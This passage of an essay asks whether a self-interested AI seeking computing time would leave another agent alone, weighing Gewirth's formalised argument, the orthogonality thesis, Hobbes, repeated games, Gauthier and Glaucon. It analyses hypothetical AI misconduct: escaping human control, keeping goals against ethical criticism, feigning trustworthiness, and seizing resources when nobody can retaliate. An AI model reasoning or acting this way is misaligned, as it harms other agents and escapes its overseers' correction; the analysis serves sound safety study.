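In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), they report that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. They also found that Gewirth's stated premises were not enough, and they added several of their own:

- Being an agent is essential to whoever is one, so anyone who is an agent from their own standpoint is an agent from everybody else's.
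- If something is possible, and is by definition good for an agent, then it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is impossible in every situation still open.

With these premises, the disputed part of the argument runs as follows:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me.
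2. So it ought to be the case that I have them.
3. So it ought to be possible for me to have them.
4. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a claim right as an obligation of the kind in line 4. The important step is from line 1 to line 2, and it depends on the axiom about goodness, which they write in nearly this form:

◇φ → O(φ | □Good(a, φ))

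Here φ is any state of affairs and *a* is any agent. The diamond means "possibly", the box means "true by definition, from every standpoint", and O(φ | ψ) means that φ ought to be so given ψ. They say that the axiom represents the intuitive idea of seeking the good, and that it gives rise to an instrumental obligation. An instrumental obligation belongs to a particular agent, as when the seeker ought to protect its own freedom. But the formula is stronger than that, because its O does not specify who is under the obligation. Line 2 therefore means that the seeker's freedom ought to exist, which is a demand on the world at large. Williams's agent accepts that it ought to defend itself but declines to make any such demand, so it would reject the axiom.

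The axiom also applies to every agent *a* from the start. Anyone who accepts it has already agreed that whatever is necessarily good for the holder ought to be so, so the step from "I have this right" to "every agent has this right" needs no further argument. Line 3 repeats a step from Gewirth's example of the fire. Line 4 depends on the axiom about interference, which oddly implies that if an earthquake makes it impossible for the holder to act, somebody has interfered with the holder. Beyleveld's defence of Gewirth relied on distinguishing attacks from earthquakes.

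A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from axioms, but not that the axioms are true. If someone added the axiom that whatever the strongest agent wants ought to happen, Isabelle would also confirm that the holder ought to hand over its computing time. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked that their axioms are consistent by having a program find a situation, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all of them hold. They call the axiom about goodness the weakest implicit premise they could come up with. An agent can reject this axiom and accept everything else they assume, and their proof then gives it no reason to accept line 2.

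The logic they used also counts against the comparison with the circle. In Carmo and Jones's system, something can be obligatory only if it is possible for it not to happen. So if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with the holder, it must be possible for somebody to interfere.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wanted to show that software can represent a complicated ethical theory, not to defend Gewirth, and they say the merits of their work do not depend on Kornai's proposal. A later description of the project, *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), suggests building the PGC into virtual agents to constrain their behaviour whenever no other rule applies. This might well work, but the constraint would come from whoever installed the PGC.

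### The difficulties Kornai concedes

Even if the proof were flawless, Kornai sees a danger that an AI might not recognise humans as agents, just as people have often denied others their rights by declaring them subhuman. Kornai suggests that humans could start by treating each other better, since a higher intelligence has little reason to look favourably on a species that lets its own members starve. Engineers could also give AI the ability to detect agents and make it value that ability, or somebody might prove that every agent ought to have it. But making an AI value the ability would mean installing a value, and Kornai had hoped not to depend on values. He also has no proof that every agent ought to have the ability, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assume that agents count as agents from every standpoint. Recognition is probably not the hardest problem, though, because the seeker has to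 predict how the holder will resist, and it can hardly do so without treating the holder as something with purposes.

An AI might also not be a single "I". Gewirth's argument begins with the words "I act", and Kornai notes that a loose coalition of AIs could deny that any unified "I" exists. Firing squads already spread responsibility in this way. Kornai replies that anyone who contributes to a violation, even unknowingly, shares the guilt, and that an agent cannot escape responsibility by building an instrument to commit the violation for it. His reply settles who is to blame, but it does not restrain a system in which no part regards itself as the one acting. The formal proof does not cover such a system either, because it assigns exactly one agent to each standpoint.

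Kornai also distinguishes agents from instruments. In his view, the argument applies only to something that chooses its goals voluntarily, and a system with a compulsion too strong to override is merely an instrument, for which its creator is responsible. The argument would therefore not apply to an AI with a fixed goal that it could not revise, although such an AI is one of the main things a safety mechanism needs to stop.

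Kornai also admits that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild". People often live with contradictions, as when they eat cheesecake while thinking "I know I shouldn't". Robert Nozick remarked that a person willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily" with their old belief. Kornai responds by citing Kant, Kierkegaard and Sartre, who thought that morality depends on personal integrity. Kierkegaard and Sartre held that someone unwilling to be themselves is in despair. But an AI need not feel despair, and Kornai acknowledges that engineers can already build systems that keep working when their data are inconsistent.

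Kornai puts more weight on competition. He hopes for a theorem that any system of deduction that can prove more than its rivals can also prove the PGC. The AIs that reasoned best would then be able to derive the principle, and they would restrain the others. Kornai describes this part as speculative. Even if he is right, an AI that can prove that others have rights need not respect them. It could use the strongest available logic for engineering and ignore this one conclusion. The appeal to competition also changes the kind of reason the AI has to respect the PGC, because it would now do so in order to survive. Kornai says the limit would also apply to a single dominant AI, but such an AI would have no competitors to restrain it.

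### Why care about being an agent?

David Enoch's objection can be raised even if the proof contains no mistake. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he imagines a "shmagent", just like an agent except that it lacks whatever aim or commitment philosophers have built into the idea of agency. If someone tells the shmagent that it is not really acting, it can reply that it is content to do something very similar instead. Similarly, a person who moves chess pieces without trying to win may not be playing chess, but this matters only if the person has a reason to play.

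Enoch was mainly criticising Korsgaard, who thinks that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, and David Velleman, who thinks that action aims at making sense of oneself. A Korsgaardian reply is that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess, because people have to choose what to do, and choosing to do nothing is still a choice. A Vellemanian reply, close to Beyleveld's, is that whoever asks for a reason is already an agent. Enoch later answered that being unable to leave a game does not by itself give anyone a reason to play it well.

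These replies are weaker for AI than for humans. People cannot help deliberating about what to do, but engineers decide what to put into an AI. If agency requires a concern for unity or self-understanding, they may be able to build a system that plans effectively without that concern, and the system might never ask for a reason. This problem is less serious for Gewirth, because his definition of agency requires only voluntary action for a purpose, which the seeker cannot give up while still seeking computing time. But a less demanding definition also supports fewer conclusions, and merely pursuing a purpose does not seem to commit the seeker to saying that others ought not to interfere. If Gewirth's defenders add enough to the definition to secure that commitment, the seeker can do without what they added and be a shmagent.

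### Intelligence and final goals

Kornai thinks that Gewirth's argument, if free of error, would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand it. Bostrom gave this name to the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats it as a separate premise from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will value the same means. If the orthogonality thesis is true, making an AI very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

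*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong version, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment. On the weak version, each such combination is possible in at least one environment. If competition eliminated every AI that ignored the PGC, as Kornai hopes, that would refute only the strong version, because a highly intelligent AI without competitors could still ignore the principle.

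Gewirth and Bostrom could both be right, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense. He considered the possibility that moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, and replied that an AI might plan superbly but lack whatever that full understanding requires. Gewirth would call such an AI irrational, but it could still exist and achieve its goals.

Other critics doubt that intelligence and values can be fully separated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect intelligent organisms to value something, but not to expect them to respect each other. Evolution also produced cuckoos, which leave their eggs for other birds to raise. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve the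 behaviour of robots, argues that its data challenge the thesis because systems acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible. Companies train current models on human writing and then train them further to behave acceptably, so the models' good answers show only that intelligence can go with decent judgement.

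Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). The usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival has two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and ask whether they are ethical. The second is plausible only if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

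Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defended the usual argument. The theory of AI goals that he and his co-authors discuss in their 2020 paper suggests an answer: an AI will normally want to keep its final goal, since changing it would make the AI less likely to achieve it. An AI may therefore be able to reflect on its goals without being inclined to change them. An AI seeking computing time could understand every ethical criticism of its plan, judge each one by how much computing time it would gain from accepting it, and continue with the plan.

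Müller and Cannon's objection to the orthogonality thesis requires reflection to change an agent's goals, but the ability to reflect does not guarantee that it will. When people revise their goals after thinking about them, it is usually because they notice a conflict with something else they care about. Gewirth's argument, if it were sound, would provide a standard that did not depend on what the agent already cared about. Without such a standard, the orthogonality thesis survives the objection.

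### Seeing, accepting and acting

The proposal to bind AI with Gewirth's argument rests on three predictions: that the AI will see the argument, accept it, and act on it. Kornai combines the last two in his definition of "convince", under which one agent convinces another when the second acknowledges the first's position as right and lets that position guide its future actions.

An advanced AI would very probably understand the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites research in which language models show consistently high moral understanding. Software can already check the formal proof.

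It is more doubtful that an AI would accept the argument. An AI able to follow the proof could also find the axiom that links "good for me" to "ought to be so", and could reject it without contradicting its other beliefs. If the axiom is false, the hope that safety will increase with rationality is mistaken, because a better reasoner would be more likely to notice the weak step. A less able AI might accept the argument and behave well as a result, but it might stop once its reasoning improved.

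An AI that accepted the PGC might still not act on it, or might later stop doing so. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even if offered a reward. She argues that a superintelligent AI that could rewrite itself might choose not to delete its moral sense, provided that it truly identified with its values and that humans recognised it as an agent with rights of its own. The tendency to preserve one's goals supports part of her argument, since an AI that already values other agents' freedom has a reason to go on valuing it. That tendency also gives an AI that has never valued their freedom a reason not to start. A proof of the PGC would therefore restrain the seeker only if it already cared enough about consistency, or if its designers had made it act on its conclusions about what it ought to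 do.

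## Why self-interested agents may keep to non-interference

The prudential case for restraint is that an agent that cares nothing for others will usually get more of what it wants by leaving them alone. Unlike Gewirth's argument, this one does not depend on the agent caring about consistency. "Self-interested" here means only that the agent acts for its own goals, whatever they are.

The calculation that led the strong seeker to seize the holder's computing time covered only one encounter. Afterwards the holder may strike back, and others who hear of the seizure may refuse to deal with the seeker or may join forces against it.

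### Why the strong are vulnerable

Hobbes based his case for restraint on vulnerability. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he admits that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but thinks the differences too small for anyone to rely on. The weakest can kill the strongest, he writes, "by secret machination, or by confederacy with others".

A moderate advantage in strength does little to remove this danger. Suppose the seeker has a 95 per cent chance of winning each fight, and a single defeat would destroy it. If it fights twenty times to get what it needs, its chance of surviving is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

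Hobbes concluded that people do better to give up the liberty to do whatever they like, if others do too. A later chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, says people should acknowledge each other as equals even if they are unequal by nature, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. Hobbes adds that people need to keep some rights when they make peace, including the right to govern their own bodies, to have air and water, and to move from place to place. These resemble Gewirth's generic conditions of agency, but Hobbes presents them as terms of peace, so someone who accepted fewer rights out of weakness or fear would have only those rights under his argument.

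Hobbes also thought that some refusals were imprudent. He held that anyone who fights to keep things they do not need but others cannot do without is to blame for the war that follows. By this standard, a holder that left its machines idle while the seeker needed them to survive would be to blame.

### The Foole's question

Even if everyone gains from mutual restraint, one agent may gain more by breaking an agreement that the others keep. Hobbes attributes this idea to a character called the Foole, who accepts that breaking a covenant is called injustice. The Foole asks whether it might still be reasonable, particularly when the gain is large enough to let the breaker ignore "the power of other men".

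Hobbes replies only about covenants in which one side has already performed, or in which some power can enforce performance. Suppose the holder has already handed over the computing time, and the seeker must decide whether to pay. Hobbes would give it these reasons to pay:

- What makes an act reasonable is what the agent could foresee, so a reckless betrayal that happens to succeed was still unreasonable.
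- Where everyone is a potential enemy, nobody can survive without allies.
- Someone who breaks a covenant shows that they think it reasonable to deceive those who help them. Allies would accept or keep such a person only by mistake, and nobody can plan on other people's mistakes.

How far this works depends on the chance of discovery. If an agent gains *G* by betrayal, would lose *L* if its allies left, and has a chance *d* of being found out by them, betrayal is worthwhile when *G* > *d* × *L*. If the seeker saves 30 by not paying, and would lose 3,000 without allies, betrayal is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1 per cent. Hobbes's argument is strong where allies are vital and secrets are hard to keep. But others learn nothing from a secret breach, and an agent that can estimate the odds may know that a particular breach is safe.

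The Foole also mentions seizing a kingdom, after which the winner might have nobody left to fear. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect a rebellion to succeed, and that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel in turn. Both answers are plausible for human usurpers, but they would not deter an agent that was almost certain to win and that nobody could later overthrow.

### The prisoner's dilemma

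Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the Foole's problem more precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two soldiers must each decide whether to stay at their mortars or flee from an advancing enemy. If both stay, they stop the enemy but are probably injured, and each gets 2. If both flee, the enemy captures them, and each gets 1. If only one flees, he escapes unharmed and gets 3, while the other dies and gets 0.

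Each soldier does better by fleeing, whatever the other does, so both flee and get 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if both stayed. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Promising to stay does not help, because each soldier still gains by breaking the promise.

The problem remains when one party acts first. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Claudia and Laura exchange promises, and Claudia must keep hers first. If Claudia suspects that Laura reasons like the Foole, she will not keep her promise, so neither will Laura, and both will be worse off than if they had kept their promises. The Foole's reasoning can therefore harm anyone known to accept it.

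The same structure applies to non-interference. Suppose the seeker and the holder both own machines, and every month each decides whether to raid the other's. The table gives the seeker's payoff first.

| | Holder refrains | Holder raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeker refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seeker raids** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By convention, *T* is the payoff from exploiting someone who refrains (5), *R* is the payoff when both refrain (3), and *P* is the payoff when both raid (1). Suppose each owner would also earn 3 if the other did not exist, which makes 3 the no-interaction baseline. Game theorists usually call refraining "cooperation", but here it only means that the two owners leave each other alone.

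### When the game repeats

If the owners meet only once, both raid. If they expect to keep meeting, a raid today can leave the raider worse off later. The simplest strategy that has this effect is grim trigger, in which an owner refrains from raiding until the other side raids, and then raids in every round after that.

Suppose the holder follows grim trigger and the seeker's discount factor is δ, so that a payoff next month is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. If the seeker always refrains, it gets

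R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If it raids now, it gets *T* once and *P* in every later month:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Refraining is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, refraining is worth 30 to the seeker and raiding 14. If the factor is 0.3, refraining is worth about 4.3 and raiding about 5.4, so the seeker raids. The holder's threat is credible because once both sides are raiding, neither gains by stopping alone.

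The discount factor also reflects how likely the relationship is to continue. An agent that cares about next month as much as this one, but sees only a 40 per cent chance of another meeting, has an effective discount factor of 0.4 and will raid. If both sides know which round is the last, they will both raid in it. They then have nothing to lose by raiding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

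Even a patient agent may raid its neighbour if a raid is very profitable or the neighbour's retaliation would do little harm. If a successful raid brought 21 instead of 5, the seeker would need a discount factor of at least 0.9 to keep to non-interference. With the original payoffs, but with mutual raiding leaving the seeker 2.8, the threshold would be about 0.91.

Grim trigger gives a simple formula, but it is a poor rule for agents that make mistakes, because one misread log could start a permanent conflict. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleagues compared strategies for repeated dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that a successful agent should be willing to cooperate at first but ready to stop, at least for a while, with anyone who exploits it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson later showed that in many settings only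 some members of a group need to punish. But the punisher often bears a loss while everyone else shares the benefit, so self-interested agents may leave punishment to others.

### Stable but unfair arrangements

Refraining forever is only one of many equilibria in the repeated game. Roughly, the folk theorem is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than they could secure if the others were hostile. Either owner can secure 1 a month by always raiding, so any feasible pattern that gives both of them a higher monthly average can be stable, including some very unfair ones.

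Suppose the seeker raids every second month, the holder never raids, and both raid forever if either departs from this pattern. The seeker averages 4 a month and the holder 1.5. If both have discount factors of at least 0.85, neither gains by departing. The holder tolerates the raids because it would get only 1 a month if both raided, although it would get 3 if the seeker left it alone. By the no-interaction baseline this is coercion, and the prospect of future punishment sustains it just as well as it sustains peace.

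Boyd and Richerson similarly show that a group willing to punish can make almost any social norm stable, good or bad. Patient, self-interested agents in a repeated game can therefore have good reason to leave each other alone, but they may not settle on doing so when one of them can collect tribute.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to show that self-interested agents have reason to keep fair agreements even if they will never meet again. *Morals by Convention*, a doctoral thesis on his theory, explains that he shifted the question from whether it is rational to keep an agreement to whether it is rational to be disposed to keep it.

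Gauthier compared straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever benefits them most at the time, with constrained maximisers, who keep fair agreements with people they expect to keep them too, even when they could gain by cheating. A constrained maximiser does this only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated, so she does not let known cheats exploit her. An owner who refrains from raiding only for fear of retaliation is still a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier denies that constrained maximisation is "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise" (quoted in MacIntosh, 1989, *Two Gauthiers?*).

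Gauthier also had to define a fair deal. In his account, each bargainer first claims the most it could gain from the deal, and its concession is the share of that claim it then gives up. The fair deal makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the earlier example of the two farms, agreement added 30 when neither threatened the other, so each could claim 30. In the fair deal, each gives up half its claim and gains 15.

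Whether the constrained disposition pays depends on how well people can recognise it in each other. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) sets out Gauthier's calculation. Exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, no cooperation 1/3, and being exploited 0. The calculation uses three quantities:

- *r* is the share of the population that is constrained.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
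- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for a cooperator and is exploited.

Everyone starts from 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains a further 1/3 when she cooperates successfully and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her, so her expected payoff is

1/3 + r × p × 1/3 − (1 − r) × q × 1/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone, so his expected payoff is

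1/3 + r × q × 2/3.

If half the population is constrained, *r* is 1/2, and the constrained maximiser does better when p/6 − q/6 > q/3, which simplifies to *p* > 3*q*. Mutual recognition must therefore be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If *q* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.6, both dispositions yield 0.4. If *p* rises to 0.8, the constrained maximiser gets about 0.43 and the straightforward one still gets 0.4.

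For other populations, *p*/*q* must exceed 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, recognition must be more than eleven times as likely as exploitation. Even if almost everyone is constrained, it must be more than twice as likely. The disposition is hardest to justify where trustworthy partners are rare, which is where a society would most need people to adopt it.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) refines this calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, then objects that it may apply only to one agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation takes *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they all choose. If *p* is four times *q*, the constrained disposition benefits an agent only when more than a third of the population has it. When fewer have it, each of them has reason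 to give it up, and it may disappear from the population. Gauthier's argument can explain why a trustworthy community would stay trustworthy, but not how self-interested agents would create one.

### Seeming trustworthy

The obvious objection is that an agent would do even better by only seeming constrained, since it could enter the same agreements and then break them whenever it would gain by doing so. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls raising this objection against an early version of the theory.

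Gauthier replied that people are "translucent", meaning that they can hide their intentions only some of the time. A would-be cheat will therefore sometimes give himself away and miss the benefits of cooperation. Gauthier added that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at detecting insincerity.

But cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding that they cheat. Suppose again that half the population is constrained and *p* is 0.8. If cheats learn to deceive people twice as often, so that *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the constrained maximiser's payoff falls to 0.4 and the cheat's rises to about 0.47. People are translucent because they blush and gossip. An artificial agent might be much more opaque, or much more transparent, since programs can sometimes read each other's code.

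Even if nobody could fake the disposition, an agent might do better by dropping it at the right moment. MacIntosh considers a dilemma in which the other party moves first. Once that party has cooperated, the constrained disposition has served its purpose, and the reasoning that favoured adopting it now favours dropping it. Parfit makes a similar point about promises that someone could break quickly and in secret. The disposition helps an agent negotiate an agreement, but doesn't always benefit the agent when the time comes to keep it.

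Gauthier's answer depends on an unusual view of rationality, that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. Parfit tests this view with a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but suppose that, while drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It is hard to believe that this act is also rational, even though it comes from a disposition that benefits him.

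MacIntosh considers two readings of the disposition. If it is a permanent mechanism that forces the agent to cooperate, the agent may be glad to have it, but its later cooperation is neither free nor rational by Gauthier's definition. If it is a new preference for cooperating with others who share it, cooperation is free and rational, but the agent is no longer restraining itself, because it is doing what it most wants. MacIntosh thinks the second reading fits most of Gauthier's theory better.

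These objections succeed against the claim that keeping a promise is always rational, even when breaking it would serve the agent better. They are weaker against the claim that a rational agent might make itself trustworthy, because a partner cares whether the agent will keep its word, not whether doing so is rational. Agents usually have reason to keep their goals as they are, but an agent that could change its preferences, and prove that it had, might adopt a real preference for honouring agreements if others would not make agreements with it otherwise.

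The same reasoning can also favour coercive dispositions. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One becomes disposed to carry out his threats, hoping to make the other his slave, and the other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. The first then has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the second to refuse and die, but later revised his view to avoid this conclusion. As the example shows, a reputation for carrying out threats can be useful, just as a reputation for keeping promises can. Gauthier therefore needed a separate reason to exclude gains from coercion.

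### The proviso against gaining at others' expense

Gauthier's reason was a proviso, adapted from John Locke, that forbids making someone else worse off unless this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself through dealing with them. The proviso applies before bargaining begins, so the two farmers must start negotiating from the 40 and 50 they would earn alone, whatever the upstream farmer could threaten to do to the river.

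He argued that self-interested agents would accept the proviso because agreements that rest on coercion do not last. The thesis on his theory recounts his example, in which slave-owners propose to end slavery on terms that still favour themselves. The slaves agree, since almost anything is better than slavery, but once free they have no reason to keep an agreement they made only because they were slaves. Similarly, if the downstream farmer found another source of water and could earn 50 alone, she would have reason to keep an agreement that gave her 65 but not one that gave her 47.5.

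This argument works only if the stronger party gives up its power to coerce or would lose too much by using it. Suppose slavery brings the owners 10 units of benefit but enforcing it uses up 4, while voluntary cooperation on fair terms would bring them 7. The owners would do better to free the slaves, because slavery leaves them with only 6. If enforcement used up only 1, slavery would leave them with 9, and they would have no self-interested reason to accept the proviso.

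*Morals by Convention* collects objections from other critics, who think the proviso permits too much. It lets a rich man refuse a starving woman the crumbs from his table, because his refusal leaves her no worse off than she would be without him. Donald Hubin and Mark Lambeth point out that it may also permit slavery if the slaves would otherwise belong to someone crueller, since they are better off with their present owner. The harm that other people would do then lowers the standard that the owner has to meet.

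### Who is owed restraint

The prudential case gives the seeker reason to leave the holder alone if the holder can retaliate or withhold something the seeker needs, or has allies who would do either for it. Even a physically weak holder can have this protection, as a child does when its parents would defend it. Under Gewirth's principle, by contrast, the seeker would owe the holder restraint simply because the holder is an agent. David Hume imagined creatures too weak to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Prudence would give the seeker no reason to spare such creatures unless somebody else objected.

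A self-interested agent's reasons for keeping the peace can also change. The seeker has more to lose by attacking the holder if the holder becomes its only supplier, and less to lose if it finds another supplier or expects never to meet the holder's allies again. An agent that keeps the peace only for these reasons has an incentive to weaken them, for example by stockpiling whatever the holder could withhold or dividing the holder from its allies.

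## Why enough power may make restraint unnecessary

Prudence protects the holder only while somebody can make an attack on it leave the attacker worse off. If nobody can, the same reasoning favours attack. Plato gives this argument to a character called Glaucon in *The Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Glaucon says he does not believe it himself, but has never heard a satisfactory answer and wants one from Socrates.

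Glaucon describes a view on which the best thing is to wrong others and escape punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. Most people cannot have the first without risking the second, so they agree not to wrong one another. On this view, justice is that compromise, and people accept it because they are too weak to do better. Glaucon says that anyone able to resist such an agreement "would be mad" to submit to it.

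Glaucon illustrates the view with a story about Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. Gyges gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and one by an unjust man, and claims that both would end up behaving the same way.

Glaucon claims that wrongdoing benefits anyone who can escape punishment, and that everyone in this position would do wrong. The second claim is a prediction about human psychology, and an invented story is not evidence for it. The first is about what serves an agent's goals, so it applies to the seeker. In the discussion of Hobbes, betrayal benefited the agent when the gain was greater than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss that would follow. Gyges's ring reduces the chance of discovery to zero, while overwhelming strength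 reduces the loss to zero, so a strong enough agent doesn't need to hide its betrayal.

David Hume considers this second possibility in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his second *Enquiry* (1751). He argues that rules about property and promises exist because they are useful, and stop applying when they are not. Nobody would need property if everything were as plentiful as air, and survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them. He then imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak that they could "never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humans, he says, "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever humans wanted.

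Hume says that "the laws of humanity" would still bind people to treat these creatures gently, but the creatures' only protection would be people's compassion and kindness. The seeker has neither compassion nor kindness for the holder, because it places no value on the holder's interests.

### When the victim cannot strike back

In the earlier raiding game, mutual restraint brought each owner 3 a month, exploiting someone who refrained brought 5, and mutual raiding brought 1, so a patient seeker refrained. Now suppose that a raid removes the holder permanently. The seeker gets 5 in the month of the raid and 4 a month afterwards: 3 from its own machines and 1 from the holder's, which it runs less well than the holder did. Putting 4 in place of 1 in the formula for the lowest discount factor that supports restraint gives

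δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 4) = 2.

A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. At 0.9, refraining is worth 30 to the seeker, and removing the holder is worth

5 + (0.9 × 4) / (1 − 0.9) = 41.

At 0.3 the figures are about 4.3 and 6.7. Patience made the holder safer in the original game, but here it makes an attack more attractive, because a patient seeker puts more weight on the extra 1 it will earn in every later month.

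The strategy that kept the peace works only if the holder can survive the first raid and raid back, and that condition no longer holds. To avoid punishment, the seeker would only have to take away the holder's means of retaliation, not destroy the holder.

The result also depends on how much the seeker can earn after removing the holder. If it could earn only 2.5 a month, the threshold would be 0.8, and a seeker more patient than that would refrain even though nobody could retaliate. Attacking is the better choice at every level of patience only because the holder's machines are still useful without the holder.

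### How much strength counts

So far the seeker's chance of winning a fight has been a number chosen for the example. Economists who study conflict usually derive it from what each side puts into the fight, using what they call a contest success function. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, takes the standard one from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the seeker puts in effort *a* and the holder effort *b*, the seeker's success is

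p = aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ).

Here *p* can be either the seeker's chance of winning everything or the share of the prize that the seeker gets, and *m* measures how much an advantage in effort counts. If the seeker puts in three times as much effort as the holder, *p* is 0.63 when *m* is 0.5, 0.75 when *m* is 1, and 0.96 when *m* is 3. A high *m* can matter more than a large lead in effort. If the seeker puts in twice the holder's effort, *p* is 0.94 when *m* is 4, but if it puts in ten times the holder's effort, *p* is only 0.91 when *m* is 1.

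In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observes that poorer or smaller contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to devote a larger share of their resources to fighting.

A simple model shows why. One side has 200 units of resources and the other has 100. Each divides its units between production and fighting, and the two then fight over everything produced, with *m* equal to 1. Moving a unit from production to fighting reduces output by the same amount whichever side does it, so both do best by putting the same amount, 75 units, into fighting. This is three-quarters of the poorer side's resources but only three-eighths of the richer side's. Together they produce 150 units, and each gets 75. The poorer side has caught up, but both have less than if neither had fought.

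However, Hirshleifer finds that the paradox has a limit, since the richer side gains relative to the poorer one if conflict is decisive enough. In the same model, a side with ten times its rival's resources ends up with about 2.3 times its rival's income when *m* is 1, but about 15 times when *m* is 4.

Decisiveness also affects whether rivals can coexist. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) uses "anarchy" for a system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Such a system can be orderly, but it lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns (low decisiveness, *m*) and every participant's income stays above what it needs to survive. Otherwise, anarchy may turn into a hierarchy or into formless disorder, which Hirshleifer calls "amorphy".

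These results qualify Hobbes's claim that the weak can always threaten the strong. When conflict is indecisive, the weak can do surprisingly well by fighting hard. But if the seeker could disable all of the holder's machines at once, a moderate lead might be enough to end the rivalry.

### Compliance without a fight

A strong agent may not have to fight at all. In the earlier example of two farms on a river, the upstream farmer improved his share of a deal by threatening to divert the water, and he never had to do it. The mathematician John Nash developed a general theory of such threats. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, considers two people whose interests partly conflict and who can make enforceable agreements. As Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe it, his game has two stages. Each player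 first chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The players then agree on the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where *u* is what a player gets from the agreement and *d* is what it would get if the threats were carried out.

If the players can divide a total *S* in any proportion, the first player gets (S + d₁ − d₂) / 2. A threat therefore benefits the player who makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other player more, and the gain is half the difference. Diverting the river would leave the upstream farmer worse off by 5 and his neighbour worse off by 40, so the upstream farmer gains 17.5 by threatening to do it.

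Suppose the downstream farmer can make a threat too. She could close the only road to market, which would lower her payoff by 2 and the upstream farmer's by 20. The table gives his payoff first.

| Who threatens | Disagreement point | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40, 50 | 55, 65 |
| Upstream farmer only | 35, 10 | 72.5, 47.5 |
| Downstream farmer only | 20, 48 | 46, 74 |
| Both | 15, 8 | 63.5, 56.5 |

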